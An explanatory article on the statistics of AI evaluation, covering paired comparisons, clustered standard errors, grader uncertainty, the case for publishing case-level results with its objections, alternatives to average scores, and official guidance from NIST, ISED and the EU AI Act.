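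ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them if they attempted the same cases, though the post suggests that an overlap may mean there is no statistical reason to think one is better. Suppose model A solved 400 of 500 cases, and model B solved the same 400 plus ten more. The intervals around their scores of 80% and 82% would overlap heavily, but if the models were equally good, one of them would win all ten cases on which they differed only about once in 500 comparisons.

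### Cases that come in groups

The standard errors above are too small if the cases are related, such as ten questions about one reading passage. Miller's correction, called a clustered standard error, adds a term for cases in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different cases from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If cases in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For example, a test might have ten passages of ten questions each, and a system might get every question right on eight passages and every question wrong on two. The ordinary standard error is then 4 points, but the clustered one is 12.6, because the 100 questions give only as much information as ten independent ones.

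Real tests can come close to that. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic models when accounting for clustering, compared with 0.44 otherwise. By that measure, DROP is about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the unclustered one on MGSM, which translates the same school mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

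Paraphrases of one question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

### Uncertainty from the grader

An interval based only on cases and runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* had three language models grade 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The graders rated 94% of the items safe and disagreed mainly over the remaining, borderline items. Differences between graders contributed 44% of the uncertainty in the average, which more items of the same kind would not have removed. The interaction between grader and item contributed another 17%. Using three graders and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would lower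 the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

Many published improvements may be too small to hold up with a different grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated the smallest difference that each of four sets of test items can reliably detect, and found values from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. The grading panel included a deliberately weak model, which probably raised these thresholds. An improvement below them may also still be real for the grader used to measure it.

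Readers often can't make this check themselves. In an audit of 628 papers, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Only 46% to 67% reported uncertainty of any kind.

### The argument for publishing case-level results

Paired comparisons, clustered errors and error overlap all require the result for each case. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Their argument for changing this, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* takes further, has four premises:

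- People who decide where to use a system need to know how it performs in particular situations.
- An average can't tell them, because very different patterns of error produce the same average.
- Evaluators can't foresee every breakdown that someone will later need, so adding a few more averages won't be enough.
- Every evaluation already produces the case-level results, and recreating them is expensive for anyone else.

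If all four hold, evaluators should publish case-level results by default.

Burnell and colleagues give a medical example of what an average score can hide. An AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the averages might replace its radiologists, but knowing about the missed cancers would give it a reason to use both.

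The third premise is the most open to dispute, since an evaluator could publish scores for the subgroups that seem important. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives a good counterexample from a test of basic deduction in the bAbI collection. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items on which the same models tended to do well. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The score therefore partly reflects which animals a model tends to name, and few evaluators would have thought to publish a separate score for each answer.

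Case-level results can also show which questions need checking. On one MMLU question, models that did well on the rest of the test were less likely to answer correctly (a correlation of −0.45). The answer key may be wrong, or the question may be ambiguous.

To show that publication is practical, the same researchers built OpenEval, an archive of model responses in a common format. Early in 2026 it held about 10 million responses to 155,000 items, and it has since grown to more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so estimates of difficulty will be much more reliable for some datasets than for others.

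The argument also depends on someone using the data, and the record is encouraging. Kim and colleagues could compare the wrong answers of hundreds of models only because two leaderboards had published them.

### Objections and replies

Publishing test questions makes it easier for them to end up in training data. OpenEval responds that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders can check the published responses for signs of contamination. These measures work mainly for developers who want a clean test. ISED points out that developers can also generate new training material from published questions, so reducing the risk much would require withholding a large share of the test.

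Evaluators can publish results without publishing questions. A table of passes and failures under anonymous case numbers is enough to pair models' results case by case and measure how much their failures overlap, though readers can't use it to find a wrong answer key or the pattern in the bAbI test. Some evaluators already keep questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on data their developers can't see.

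Case-level results can leak answers even when the answer key is hidden. On a test with four options per question, a developer could submit three sets of answers, all A, all B and all C. If the results showed which questions each set got right, the developer could work out the whole key. An evaluator who publishes case-level results should limit submissions or delay publishing the results.

Privacy is harder to protect when the cases are patients or families. The most informative failures often involve unusual people, and an unusual combination of facts can identify someone even without a name. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results have to stay private, but note that medicine and psychology share data despite similar concerns. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as regulators, and to the system's developer. The same arrangement would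 suit tests of dangerous knowledge, whose questions nobody should publish.

Case-level data also lets people split results into groups too small to be informative. A score of 80% on 20 cases has a standard error of about 9 points, and anyone who checks enough groups will find some differences that are due to chance. Besides the usual corrections for multiple comparisons, Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied test sets. A critic or salesperson can still quote only the subgroup that suits them, but outsiders can check the remaining groups only if the developer publishes the full data rather than selected breakdowns.

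Finally, a buyer has to choose one system and may want one number to decide by. Case-level results let the buyer calculate a number that fits the intended use. Suppose two assistants sort messages for a clinic:

| | Routine messages | Urgent messages | Test with 10% urgent | Clinic with 50% urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Assistant B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

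A scores higher on the published test, but B is better for any clinic where more than one message in six is urgent. A plain average also has weights, which the evaluator sets by choosing how many cases of each kind to include.

Publishing a model's answers takes work even after the evaluator has paid for them, because someone has to convert, check and store the files. A shared format reduces this work for each evaluator, but maintaining a common archive is a continuing cost.

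### Alternatives to the average

An evaluator who can't publish every result can still report a few summary numbers alongside the average. In this example, three systems each solve 80% of the cases in a test that is half in English and half in Spanish. The first fails each case with probability 0.2. The second always fails the same fifth of the cases, split evenly between the languages. The third solves every English case but fails each Spanish one with probability 0.4.

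| | Scattered failures | Fixed failures | Weak in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Score in the worse language | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Cases failed in all of five runs | 0.03% | 20% | 0.5% |
| True success rate on the hardest fifth of cases | 80% | 0% | 60% |

The language scores don't distinguish the first system from the second, and the share of cases that always fail barely distinguishes the first from the third. Each measure has blind spots:

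| Measure | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Score by subgroup | Gaps between the groups the evaluator recorded | Weak groups nobody labelled, and differences within a group |
| Worst-group score | How badly the least well-served group fares | The size of that group, and changes for everyone else |
| Share of cases always failed | Failures that another attempt is unlikely to fix | Cases that nearly always fail, and whether the case itself is faulty |
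| Success rate on the hardest cases | How unreliable the system is where it struggles | What those cases have in common |
| Overlap with other systems | Whether a second system would catch the errors | How often each system fails on its own |

Developers who treat the worst-group score as a target can end up accepting a large loss for one group in exchange for a small gain for another. For example, if the third system's Spanish score rose from 60% to 62% while its English score fell from 100% to 90%, the worst-group score would rise by two points even though the average fell by four.

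The measured success rate on the hardest cases tends to be too low if the same runs are used to pick those cases, because some of them failed by chance. An evaluator can avoid this by picking the cases from some of the runs and measuring success on the others. The share of cases that fail every run depends on the number of runs, since a case with a 10% chance of success fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

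### When a plain average is enough

If a postal company pays 50 cents to correct each misread postcode, and its software misreads 2% of a million letters, the bill is $10,000 whichever letters it misreads. An average is enough here because each error adds the same amount to the bill and the company cares about the total, provided the test letters resemble the real ones. The company should also want the number of test letters and the standard error, since the true error rate could easily be 5% if the 2% was measured on only 100 letters.

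An average score is not enough when some errors are far more serious than others, when errors repeatedly affect the same person, or when the mix of cases changes. If most of the misread postcodes belonged to one village, its residents would have a problem that wouldn't be visible in the company's bill.

### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance is voluntary. In its February 2026 report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. NIST tested generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models can give narrower intervals than a simple average and also estimate the difficulty of each question, but they require more assumptions.

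NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a broader draft in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents behave. Such guidance suits agent tests less well than question-and-answer tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government institutes, applies to many agent tests but refers readers elsewhere for more on agent reliability and scaffold design.

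The EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use and, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Their technical documentation will also have to include accuracy for those groups and test logs, but providers only have to give it to the authorities on request and need not publish it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.
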